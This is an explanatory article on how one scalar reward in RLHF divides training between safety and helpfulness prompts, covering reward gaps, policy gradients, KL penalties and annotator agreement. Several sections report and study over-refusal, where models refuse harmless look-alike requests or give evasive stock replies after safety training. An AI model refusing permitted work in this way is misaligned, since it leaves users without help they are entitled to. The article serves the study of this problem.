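# How a single reward divides RLHF training between safety prompts and helpfulness prompts

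## How does one reward come to train both refusal and helpfulness?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it after the model has learned to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. People compare answers, and a second network learns to predict their choices and gives each answer a single number, called the scalar reward. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward. The same network scores the answers to every prompt in the training run.

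Developers want the assistant to do what users ask, but to decline requests that would help someone do harm. The simplest form of RLHF trains both behaviors with a single scalar reward, in one run on one mixture of prompts. Developers choose the mixture, but they do not directly control how much each kind of prompt changes the model.

### From comparisons to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT. Contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The team used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score, which is higher for answers that people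 ranked higher.

The last step is reinforcement learning, which needs no further human labels. The training program draws a prompt, the model writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. The program then compares the score with an estimate of what the model's answers to that prompt usually get. The difference is called the advantage. The program changes the weights to make the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The process then repeats with the updated model and more prompts. OpenAI ran it on about 31,000 prompts using proximal policy optimization (PPO). It also subtracted from the reward a KL penalty, with coefficient β, for moving away from the model as it was before RLHF. The penalty is mainly there to keep the model from drifting into text that the reward model overrates.

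This loop has no separate mechanism for harmful requests. The model learns about refusing from whether the reward model scores refusals above or below other answers, and those scores depend on the instructions given to the contractors. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, even when a user asked for something potentially harmful. They asked the contractors to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluation. They left the harder design decisions to later work.

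For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons. In the first, crowdworkers asked the model for help and picked the more helpful of two answers. In the second, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the more harmful answer, so the other answer counted as the better one. Excluding a later batch of helpfulness data, the first set held about 96,000 comparisons and the second about 44,000.

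A reward model that the team trained mainly on one set did much worse than chance on the other. A model that had learned nothing about harm would have scored near chance, so presumably this one had learned to score either compliance or caution highly on every prompt. Reward models that the team trained on both sets together could handle both, and the larger ones depended less on the exact proportions. The team then used the combined model's score as the only reward, apart from a very small KL penalty, in a reinforcement learning run on prompts of both kinds.

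### The kinds of prompt

Developers include safety prompts to train refusal or harm avoidance. These are usually harmful requests, such as "What's the process for terminating people I don't like?" from *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). A helpfulness prompt is an ordinary request that the model should answer well, such as "Describe what happens when a hurricane forms." Borderline prompts are harmless but look harmful because of their wording or topic, such as "What steps should I take to eliminate jobs at my company?" from the same paper.

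Over-refusal is when a model declines a request it should have answered. For example, a model might refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process because the question contains the word "kill".

The names describe a developer's reason for putting a prompt into the mixture. The reward model receives only the text of the prompt and the answer, and has to work out from these whether a refusal deserves a high score. Sometimes the two aims rank the same pair of answers in opposite orders. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the question of how to become a serial killer: a complete, well-organised reply is the more helpful one, and a refusal that mentions the legal risks is the safer one. A single reward has to put one of them on top. (Dai and colleagues' own solution is to score harm with a separate cost model.)

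### What the comparisons fix, and what they leave open

To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b as

P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

R is the score, and the formula uses only the difference between the two scores. For two answers to the same prompt, that difference is the reward gap. A gap of 0 means an even chance. The higher-scoring answer should win about 73% of the time with a gap of 1, about 88% with a gap of 2, and about 95% with a gap of 3. Training adjusts the reward model until its gaps match people's choices. The loss for each comparison is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected one's.

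Since only differences count, adding 5 to both scores changes nothing. The survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states that scores differing by a common constant produce identical probabilities, so the data cannot determine the constant without an extra convention. RLHF leaves more undetermined than a chess league does, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant. Contractors are never asked to compare a good refusal of a bomb request with a good cake recipe. Adding 5 to the score of every answer about bombs and subtracting 2 from the score of every answer about cakes would therefore leave the fit to the human choices unchanged.

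A reward model's score levels on different prompts are not wholly arbitrary, because the model is a network and features it learns on one prompt carry over to others. But *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, points out that the classical limits still apply, and that scores are comparable only between items connected by similar training comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero. This adds the same constant to every score, so it doesn't change the level of bomb prompts relative to cake prompts.

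In reinforcement learning, an answer's advantage is its score minus an estimate of the expected score for that prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer to a prompt therefore doesn't change the advantages, as long as the estimate is accurate. Differences between the answers' scores still affect training. If a refusal scores 4 points higher than compliance on one prompt, and a clear explanation scores 0.5 points higher than a muddled one on another, training uses those differences without rescaling them.

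The gap between two answers' scores is the log odds that a person would choose one over the other, so it measures how reliably people prefer an answer, not how much is at stake. If nine people in ten would choose the same answer, the gap is about 2.2, whether the rejected answer explains how to poison a reservoir or just rambles. Bai and colleagues wrote that they knew of "no good reason" to use this score directly as the reward. They did so for simplicity, following earlier work, and remarked that penalizing bad behaviour more heavily might better improve the worst answers.

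### Why prompts compete

A prompt about hurricanes and a prompt about hurting people compete during training, despite having no obvious conflict, because the model has one set of weights and each training step makes one change to it.

For each answer in a batch, the program computes a gradient, the direction and size of the change in weights that would make the answer more or less likely. An answer's contribution grows with the size of its advantage. The program adds up the contributions and uses the total to update the weights at one learning rate. If two prompts push the same weight in opposite directions, their effects partly cancel. Even prompts that affect different weights can reduce each other's effect through gradient clipping, a common safeguard that shrinks the whole update when its length exceeds a limit.

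In a made-up batch, the safety prompts contribute a gradient of length 3 and the helpfulness prompts one of length 1, at right angles to each other. The combined gradient has a length of about 3.2. If the program limits that length to 1, it multiplies everything by about 0.32, so the helpfulness prompts produce only about a third of the change they would have produced alone, even though the two gradients don't conflict. The number of training steps is also limited, so giving a place in the batch to one kind of prompt takes it from the other.

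*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* (2025) reports that when one model learns several tasks together by reinforcement learning, some tasks produce significantly larger gradients than others, and these are not the tasks with more to gain. This counts against the assumption that training has the most effect where it is most useful. The finding is about tasks in general, so how far it applies to safety and helpfulness prompts remains open.

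### How refusal spreads

Shared weights have another consequence. A change that makes the model refuse one request also changes its answers to requests that were not in the batch. Lu and colleagues express this with a measure of similarity K between two prompts, which compares the gradients that the prompts produce. If training makes the model more likely to refuse prompt x, then for another prompt x′

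change in P(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x), approximately.

If the two gradients point the same way, a step that raises refusal on one raises it on the other.

The team tested the idea by fine-tuning three small open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals as the target answers. After training, the two larger models refused more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest about 75%, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless look-alikes. Both rates rose together during training. The team also tracked the smallest model's probability of refusing the hurricane question, which reached about 10% in the early and middle part of training. K between harmful prompts and their look-alikes started high and barely changed, so ordinary fine-tuning did little to separate them.

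Such prompts may be similar in quite mundane ways. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed only the harmful part from harmful training prompts. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and fetching the documents legally. Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 without safety restrictions refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up prompts. After fine-tuning with a weight of 0.2 on the harmful data and 0.8 on ordinary data, it refused 71%. With all the weight on the harmful data, it refused every one. It refused looser paraphrases less often, but at the 0.2 weighting it still refused 45% of the loosest. The model had learned to refuse in response to harmless phrases like "explain the steps" and "filing cabinet" as well as "steal".

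The wording of the refusal seems to matter as well. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split the target answers into a stock refusal and an explanation of why the request is harmful. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals, while safety stayed about the same. They conclude that the stock sentence encourages the model to rely on surface cues, which can lead it to confuse "How do I shoot someone?" with "Where can I shoot a good photo?"

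These results on spreading come from supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to copy fixed answers, so the percentages should not be applied to RLHF. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and if it refuses a harmless prompt, a good reward model gives the refusal a low score, which makes such refusals less likely. This correction happens only on prompts in the training mixture, and only if the same surface cues don't distort the reward model's scores. Both methods share the underlying cause of spreading, which is that the model has one set of weights and similar prompts produce similar gradients.

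### Two opposite worries

One worry is that helpfulness training will overwhelm safety training. Ordinary requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, and training rewards the model for complying with each of them. Because similar prompts produce similar gradients, training the model to answer the question about eliminating jobs also trains it, to some extent, to answer the question about terminating people. Bai and colleagues found that models trained only for helpfulness, the extreme case in which safety prompts have no influence, were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained for both helpfulness and safety.

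The other worry is that a few safety prompts make the whole model evasive. This happened to the same team earlier in the project, when many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The team concluded that training had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. A reply like "I can't answer that" is probably enough to score very well on a red-teaming prompt, and it is much easier to learn than being useful.

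The number of safety and helpfulness prompts would predict a model's general evasiveness, but not its trouble with harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, one refusal among twenty ordinary examples was enough to cause that trouble. Bai and colleagues partly cured their evasive models by raising the fraction of helpfulness prompts during RLHF. This changes how many prompts of each kind affect the model, but doesn't determine how strongly each prompt affects it.

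## What decides how much of the update a prompt receives?

Two prompts in the same batch can change the model by very different amounts. This follows from the policy gradient, the formula reinforcement learning uses to turn rewards into weight changes.

### The gradient for one prompt

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and R(y) the reward for that answer. Training tries to raise the expected reward, which is the sum of π(y)·R(y) over all possible answers. The reward model doesn't change during the run, so a change in the weights affects this sum only through the probabilities:

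gradient = Σ R(y) · ∇π(y),

where ∇ means the rate of change with respect to every weight. Nobody can list all possible answers, so the next step turns the sum into an average over answers that the model actually writes. Since ∇π(y) = π(y) · ∇log π(y),

gradient = E[ R(y) · ∇log π(y) ],

where E is the average over the model's own answers. The term ∇log π(y) is the log-probability gradient. It gives the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely, and its length is the rate at which log π(y) then rises.

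The log-probability gradients average to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the model can only make one answer more likely by making others less likely. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product equals their covariance. The policy gradient for a prompt is therefore, as Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write it,

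gradient = Cov( R(y), ∇log π(y) ).

If every answer to a prompt gets the same reward, whether 0 or 100, the covariance is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update on average. Adding a constant to all of one prompt's rewards doesn't change the covariance. Doubling one prompt's rewards doubles its gradient. Doubling the rewards on every prompt doubles every gradient, so each prompt's share of the update stays the same.

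A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations. The standard deviation of the rewards is the reward spread, so a small spread guarantees a small gradient. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a version of this bound. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as one over the cube root of the average reward variance (the square of the spread). This holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model could rank every pair of answers to ordinary requests correctly and still produce little learning on those requests if it scores all the likely answers almost the same.

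### Two possible answers

The covariance is easier to work with if the model has only two possible answers to a prompt. For a harmful request, these could be a refusal, which gets the higher reward, and compliance. Let p be the probability of the better answer and Δ the reward gap. The logit z = log(p / (1 − p)) measures the model's preference for the better answer. It is 0 when p = 0.5 and rises without limit as p approaches 1.

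Raising z slightly increases the log-probability of the better answer at a rate of 1 − p, and reduces that of the worse answer at a rate of p. Averaging over the two answers gives

gradient on z = p · R(better) · (1 − p) − (1 − p) · R(worse) · p = Δ · p(1 − p).

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the same expression, with rescaled rewards in place of raw ones, for a model that writes either good or bad solutions to a problem. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5. It falls to 0.09 when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and to about 0.01 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. Training contrasts answers that the model writes, and a model that nearly always gives the same answer provides little contrast.

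In this setting, adding a constant to both rewards changes the individual updates but not their average. Suppose p = 0.5 and the two rewards are 3 and 0. The formula gives 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. If the program multiplies each reward by its log-probability gradient (0.5 or −0.5), the better answer produces a push of 1.5 and the worse one a push of 0, which average 0.75. With 5 added to both rewards, the pushes become 4 and −2.5, which still average 0.75 but are each much further from it. If the program first subtracts the expected reward, both answers produce a push of exactly 0.75. Training programs use this difference, called the advantage, to reduce the noise in single updates. In Han and Hu's analysis, the noise grows without limit as the subtracted number moves away from its best value. They also point out that some programs limit how much weight an answer can get when a slightly different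 version of the model wrote it. A constant can then change even the average gradient, unless the program subtracts the prompt's average reward.

Real models can write very many different answers to a prompt. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) contains an identity that extends the formula to this case by writing the covariance as a sum over all pairs of answers. Each pair contributes the product of the two probabilities, times the reward gap, times the difference between the two log-probability gradients. A large gap therefore has little effect if the model hardly ever writes one of the answers. Suppose the model gives a recipe for poison once in a thousand attempts, and this scores 10 points below its usual reply. Leaving aside the log-probability gradients, that pair contributes about 0.01. Two answers that the model writes half the time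 each, with a gap of only 0.5, contribute 0.125.

### A batch with 10% safety prompts

Suppose 10% of the prompts in a batch are safety prompts with Δ = 3, and 90% are helpfulness prompts with Δ = 0.75. The better answer is a refusal on the safety prompts and a direct answer, rather than an evasive one, on the helpfulness prompts. The model gives the better answer half the time on both.

| Prompts | Fraction of batch | Δ | p(1 − p) | Contribution | Gradient share |
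|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.10 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 31% |
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.169 | 69% |

Each contribution is the product of the three numbers before it, and the contributions add up to 0.244. Safety prompts make up 10% of the batch but supply almost a third of the gradient, because each one has four times the effect of a helpfulness prompt. If they made up 20% of the batch, they would supply half.

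The numbers are invented, but a reward model could plausibly produce them. With these gaps, about 95% of people would prefer the refusal and about 68% the direct answer. (Why some prompts get wider gaps than others is the subject of the next section.)

The table leaves out one factor. Training changes weights, not logits, and the same change in the weights can move one prompt's logit much further than another's. A group's contribution is therefore roughly

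number of prompts × Δ × p(1 − p) × size of the log-probability gradient.

Here the size of the log-probability gradient means how strongly the logit responds to the weights, since p(1 − p) already covers the rest.

### What moves each factor

Developers set the number of prompts directly. Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds and adjusted the mix of ordinary, safety and red-teaming prompts at the start of each. The reward gap comes from the reward model.

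The model's current behaviour can outweigh both. Suppose the model in the example had learned only to be helpful, and refused just 1% of harmful requests at the start. The safety prompts would then contribute 0.1 × 3 × 0.0099, or about 0.003, less than 2% of the total. The reward model would still score refusals as far above compliant answers as before, but the model would almost never write a refusal for it to score. At p = 0 training can't start, which Rad and colleagues count among the basic limits of the method.

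Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't wait for the model to write the right answer. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, compare the two methods on a small artificial task. Where reinforcement learning has a factor of p(1 − p), supervised learning has 1 − p. At p = 0.01 that is 0.99 instead of 0.0099, a hundred times as much. So even a few refusals among the examples used for fine-tuning could greatly increase the influence of safety prompts in the RLHF run that follows. (The share also changes during the run, as p does.)

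The size of the log-probability gradient is the hardest factor to predict. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the words and word pieces the model writes one at a time. Han and Hu note that the squared size of the gradient grows with the length of the answer, so a long explanation could have more effect than a one-sentence refusal. Programs that average over tokens instead of summing should remove much of this difference.

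*Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs* suggests that gradient sizes can still differ greatly between tasks. The team trained models on programming, number puzzles, competition mathematics and questions about financial tables, sampling each task with equal probability and rescaling the advantages within each prompt. The squared gradient for programming was still up to 15 times as large as for mathematics. In a second mixture, of three mathematics tasks, the squared gradient for simple arithmetic was up to 33 times as large as for the others, which makes the gradient itself up to about 5.7 times as long. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but the same advantage could go with very different gradients in different tasks. Average reward and answer length didn't explain the pattern either.

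Equal sampling and rescaled advantages should have removed most of the effect of prompt numbers and reward gaps, so the log-probability gradients are the most likely cause. On some tasks, these gradients may be longer, or those of good answers may point in more similar directions. The paper attributes the differences only to something inherent in the tasks. None of the tasks involved refusals, so it isn't clear whether this factor would favor safety or helpfulness. If safety prompts had log-probability gradients twice as long as those of helpfulness prompts, their share in the example would rise from 31% to 47%, and if theirs were half as long, it would fall to 18%.

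A developer measuring the shares in a real run also has to account for noise, because random variation between answers makes a measured gradient longer than the true one, even if the true gradient is zero. *Imbalanced Gradients* corrects for this by splitting each batch in half and multiplying the two halves' gradients together, so that the random parts cancel on average. To save computation, it does this only for the last attention block, one of the layers near the model's output.

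### When gradients oppose each other

The gradient share compares the lengths of the gradients and ignores their directions. In the example, the safety prompts contribute a gradient of length 0.075 and the helpfulness prompts one of length 0.169. If the two point the same way, the update has a length of 0.244. If they are at right angles, its length is about 0.185, and each gradient's full contribution remains in the update. If they point in opposite directions, its length is 0.094 and it follows the helpfulness gradient. The safety prompts still supply 31% of the summed magnitude, but the model gets worse on them.

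The angle at which this starts to happen follows from a short calculation. Write s and h for the lengths of the two gradients, and cos for the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for right angles and −1 for opposite directions. A small step along the combined gradient changes the expected reward on safety prompts in proportion to

s² + s·h·cos.

This is negative when the cosine is below −s/h, which is −0.44 in the example. For the helpfulness prompts, the threshold is −h/s, or −2.25, which is impossible to reach because a cosine is never below −1. So only the group with the smaller gradient can get worse.

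Schaul and colleagues studied a very small system with this kind of conflict. It has two situations and two actions, and each action is right in one of the situations. Each situation has its own weight, and both share a third weight that biases the system towards one of the actions. This fits the example if refusing and evading count as the same action and the shared weight is a general tendency to hold back. The cosine in this system is always −0.5, which is below the −0.44 threshold, so the model would refuse harmful requests slightly less often after each step as long as p stayed near 0.5 on both kinds of prompt. The interference disappears if the shared weight is removed.

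Measurements on language models have found much weaker opposition on average. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) measured the cosine between the gradient from a user's fine-tuning data and the gradient from safety data. It was 0.02 when none of the user's data was harmful, −0.05 when a quarter of it was, and −0.16 when all of it was. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the cosine between safety gradients and those for mathematics or code fluctuated around zero during fine-tuning and was often negative. At such angles, training on one group mostly has little effect on progress in the other.

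These figures come from fine-tuning, and mathematics has little to do with refusal. Borderline prompts are likely to conflict much more with safety prompts. Lu and colleagues found that harmful prompts and their harmless look-alikes have similar gradients when the model learns to refuse both. If the reward favours refusing one and answering the other, their gradients oppose each other instead. An average over the whole model can also hide conflict in parts of it. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore measures the angle separately for each attention head, a small unit that combines information from different words.

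### Speed and destination

The gradient determines how fast the model changes on a prompt, but not where the change would stop if training went on long enough. That depends on the KL penalty. For one prompt, training with the penalty maximizes

E[ R(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before RLHF, and KL is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers of the current model π. Suppose the policy is fully flexible, meaning that training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt independently. The best policy is then

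π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute π* into the objective, which becomes β·log Z − β·KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal. So π* is the only maximum, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) also proves. The formula is much older than RLHF. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces it through control theory and identifies it with the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics, in which reward takes the place of negative energy and β that of temperature.

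With two answers, the formula reduces to

z* = z_ref + Δ/β.

The logit starts at z_ref and ends up Δ/β higher. Each prompt's endpoint depends only on its own reward gap, β and what the model did before RLHF, not on the number of prompts or anything about the other prompts. In the example, with β = 0.5, the model would end up refusing 99.8% of the safety prompts and giving the direct answer to 82% of the helpfulness prompts. With β = 0.1, both figures would be above 99.9%. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that when β is small enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the original model.

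The same two-answer case shows how speed and destination fit together. With the penalty included, the gradient on the logit is

p(1 − p) · [ Δ − β(z − z_ref) ].

The bracket shrinks as the logit rises and reaches zero at z*. The factors outside the bracket affect only how fast the logit gets there. Doubling the number of safety prompts doubles the whole expression, including the penalty, so the logit reaches z* in about half as many steps. Rad and colleagues analyse a similar equation and also find a single stable endpoint for any positive β.

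Under these assumptions, safety and helpfulness wouldn't compete. In practice they do, because training ends before the model reaches the endpoint and because prompts share weights.

Rad and colleagues' experiments show the effect of stopping early. They trained a small model to write programs, with a reward of 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one, and no KL penalty. In one version, the checker rejected 70% of correct programs at random, which reduced the average reward gap between correct and wrong programs from 1 to 0.3. Their theory predicts that both versions would eventually reach the same accuracy. After 1,410 steps, the model with the reliable checker had gained 8 percentage points and the other only 3.2, but the runs were too short to test that prediction.

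Suppose that in the example each group has its own logit, there is no KL penalty, and all log-probability gradients are the same size. Training then moves p toward 1 in both groups, but the push is 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 on the helpfulness logit and 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 on the safety logit, each multiplied by p(1 − p). If training stops when the model gives the direct answer to 90% of helpfulness prompts, it will refuse only about 78% of harmful prompts. If safety prompts had made up 20% of the batch, the two rates would be equal.

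Shared weights can also change the model's final behavior. In the extreme case, the model has a single logit for holding back, which applies to every prompt. The safety prompts push it up with a strength of 0.3 and the helpfulness prompts push it down with a strength of 0.675, so the model ends up complying with almost everything if β is small. When 20% of the prompts are safety prompts, the pushes balance and the logit stays where it started. Above 20%, the model learns to refuse harmless requests too. In this case the mixture determines the final behavior, and a longer run only makes it more extreme.

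A real network lies somewhere between this case and the fully flexible one. The system that Schaul and colleagues studied has separate weights as well as a shared one. Its only stable endpoint is the right action in both situations, although training can stall for a long time before reaching it. A language model can easily distinguish a question about hurricanes from one about hurting people, so for most prompts the mixture probably affects mainly how fast the model learns. The mixture is more likely to affect what the model ends up learning for harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, because their gradients are so similar.

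## Why does a reward model separate answers more on some prompts than on others?

In the batch with 10% safety prompts, the reward gap was 3 on safety prompts and 0.75 on helpfulness prompts, so each safety prompt had four times the effect of a helpfulness prompt. A real reward model learns its gaps from people's comparisons. Their size depends partly on how often people agree, and partly on things that have little to do with agreement, such as how long the reward model trains and which answers people compared.

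### From agreement to a gap

Suppose many people compare the same two answers, and a fraction q of them choose the better one. The average Bradley–Terry loss over these choices is

−q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log(1 − σ(Δ)),

where Δ is the gap between the two scores. The slope of this loss with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is lowest when σ(Δ) = q. Solving for the gap gives the log odds of a person choosing the better answer:

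Δ = log( q / (1 − q) ).

For the gaps of 3 and 0.75 in the example, q is about 95% and 68%.

The log odds rise slowly in the middle of the range and steeply near the ends. Going from an even split to 84% agreement adds about 1.7 to the gap, and so does going from 95% to 99%. The gap is therefore widest for pairs on which almost everyone agrees.

Annotators can also agree on a preference that is unhelpful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) mentions annotators who preferred replies about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. A reward model trained on those comparisons would still learn to score replies with the number higher than replies without it.

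A gap near zero is ambiguous too. It could mean that nobody can tell the two answers apart, or that half the people strongly prefer the shorter answer and the other half strongly prefer the longer one. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces most disagreements to causes such as underspecified tasks and response style, and finds that standard reward models don't account for such splits.

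### Why fitted gaps depart from the log odds

Training data rarely includes many votes on the same pair. With a single vote, q can only be 0 or 1, so the network has to estimate the real level of agreement from similar pairs. Bai and colleagues checked these estimates by comparing the score gaps with how often people chose the higher-scoring answer. The two matched closely for reward models trained only on helpfulness data. Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning that people chose the higher-scoring answer a little more often than the gaps implied.

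The formula gives no finite gap when people are unanimous. At q = 1 the log odds are infinite and the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, so the reward model's final gap depends on when training stops.

During training, the gradient on the gap of a unanimous pair is proportional to 1 − σ(Δ). As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes, this factor is largest when the two scores are similar and vanishes as the reward model becomes confident. It is 0.5 at a gap of 0, about 0.05 at a gap of 3 and about 0.002 at a gap of 6. If the gap grew at this rate and nothing else affected it, reaching 6 would take about 18 times as long as reaching 3. It would still reach 6 eventually, whereas the gap on a pair with 68% agreement would settle at 0.75. So longer training should mainly widen the gaps on nearly unanimous pairs. If most of those pairs compare a refusal with harmful instructions,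 safety prompts would gain a larger share of the gradient even though people's opinions hadn't changed.

Regularisation, which discourages extreme values, has the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues added the average squared score to their reward model's loss, with a coefficient of 0 in the first round of training and 0.01 in the next two. The table gives the gaps between two scores that minimise the loss with and without this penalty, when one score is as far above zero as the other is below it.

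| People choosing the better answer | Gap without penalty | Gap with coefficient 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 68% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.34 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 2.69 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.56 |
| 100% | no limit | 3.91 |

The penalty hardly changes the reward gap for pairs on which people disagree, but it reduces the gap by about one point for pairs with 99% agreement. Two teams that set the penalty differently could therefore train on the same comparisons and get quite different ratios between their widest and narrowest gaps.

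Developers also influence the reward gaps between answers by choosing which comparisons to keep. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers rate how strongly they preferred an answer, dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally. This removes many near-ties, so the remaining choices probably look more unanimous than people's opinions are.

### Which differences a reward model can detect

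A reward model can reproduce people's agreement only if it detects the features that they agree about. Bai and colleagues give an example in which it failed. The question is how US presidential elections work. One answer admits to not knowing, and the other is long, sounds well researched, and gets the number of electors wrong. The honest answer is the better one, but the reward model strongly preferred the wrong one. (Researchers wrote both answers by hand, and the reward model had trained only on answers from language models, which may explain part of the failure.)

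Refusals are probably much easier to detect because they tend to use a few standard phrases. This would help a reward model separate answers on safety prompts, regardless of how much people agree on which answer is better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that if every rejected answer in the data is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about refusal or format but not subtle differences in truthfulness.

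On ordinary requests, the two answers are often very similar. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that randomly chosen pairs of answers gave much the same results as pairs deliberately made similar. The differences also become harder to detect as the answers improve. Bai and colleagues' final reward model matched people's choices in 74% of test comparisons between answers from their earliest model, 70% between answers that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and 67% between answers from models trained with RLHF.

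A reward model can also have trouble separating good answers to harmful requests. In Bai and colleagues' red-teaming task, each conversation continued from the more harmful answer, so beyond the first exchange the data contained no examples of a sophisticated reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the harm and tries to talk the user out of it. The reward model had plenty of evidence for scoring answers that give harmful instructions below a refusal, but little for scoring a thoughtful refusal above a curt one.

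### Do people agree more about safety?

The available figures don't support the idea that people agree more about safety than about helpfulness, although that would easily explain wider reward gaps on safety prompts.

For Dai and colleagues' first round of training, crowdworkers judged pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and for safety. The team also had the same collection of answers judged for overall preference, as in ordinary RLHF. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.00% for helpfulness, 66.53% for safety and 61.65% for overall preference.

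These percentages describe how often crowdworkers agree with each other, so they can't go straight into the log-odds formula. If each crowdworker independently chooses the better answer with probability q, two of them agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Assuming that the figures measure this kind of agreement and that all pairs are equally difficult, q is about 81% for helpfulness, 79% for safety and 74% for the overall judgment. The corresponding gaps are about 1.4, 1.3 and 1.1. These are only rough averages, because real pairs differ in difficulty, but they are far from a four-to-one ratio in favour of safety.

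*BeaverTails* (2023), an earlier dataset that also judges helpfulness and harmlessness separately, shows a similar pattern. Crowdworkers agreed 62.39% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 60.91% of the time about which was less harmful.

In both projects, people judged helpfulness and harmlessness on the same pairs of answers, so the figures compare two criteria rather than two types of prompt. People could find harmlessness slightly harder to judge on average and still almost all agree that a refusal is better than a working recipe for poison.

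Another figure from *BeaverTails* suggests this is plausible. Crowdworkers also labelled single answers as safe or unsafe, and agreed 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the answers were unsafe, so random labelling in the same proportions would have produced only about 51% agreement. People seem to agree quite well on whether an answer is harmful, but much less on which of two answers is more harmful. If both answers are harmless, or both harmful, the difference in harm may be small. When one is a refusal and the other gives harmful instructions, agreement on which is more harmful should be well above average.

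People can disagree about the answers even when a request is clearly harmful. *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, gave annotators a safety rule and asked whether a text broke it. Their judgments matched the benchmark's labels for 88.1% of plain requests but only 72.6% of responses.

Mu and colleagues report human agreement by type of prompt, but their figures cover what kind of answer a prompt deserves, not which of two answers is better. People confirmed 90% of the automatic labels that called for a firm refusal and 85% of those that called for compliance. The compliance prompts in this set included many borderline ones. If 15% of annotators would refuse a borderline request that the others would answer, the reward gap in favour of answering is at most about 1.7, however good the answer is.

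The lower agreement on overall preference matters most for a single reward, because ordinary RLHF uses that judgment. For the question about becoming a serial killer, crowdworkers might all agree on which answer is more helpful and which is safer. But if 60% of them put safety first and 40% put helpfulness first, the reward gap in favour of the refusal is only 0.4. Clear instructions about which to put first could widen the gap to 3 or more. In Dai and colleagues' spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgments but less than 80% of the combined ones, which also suggests confusion about priorities.

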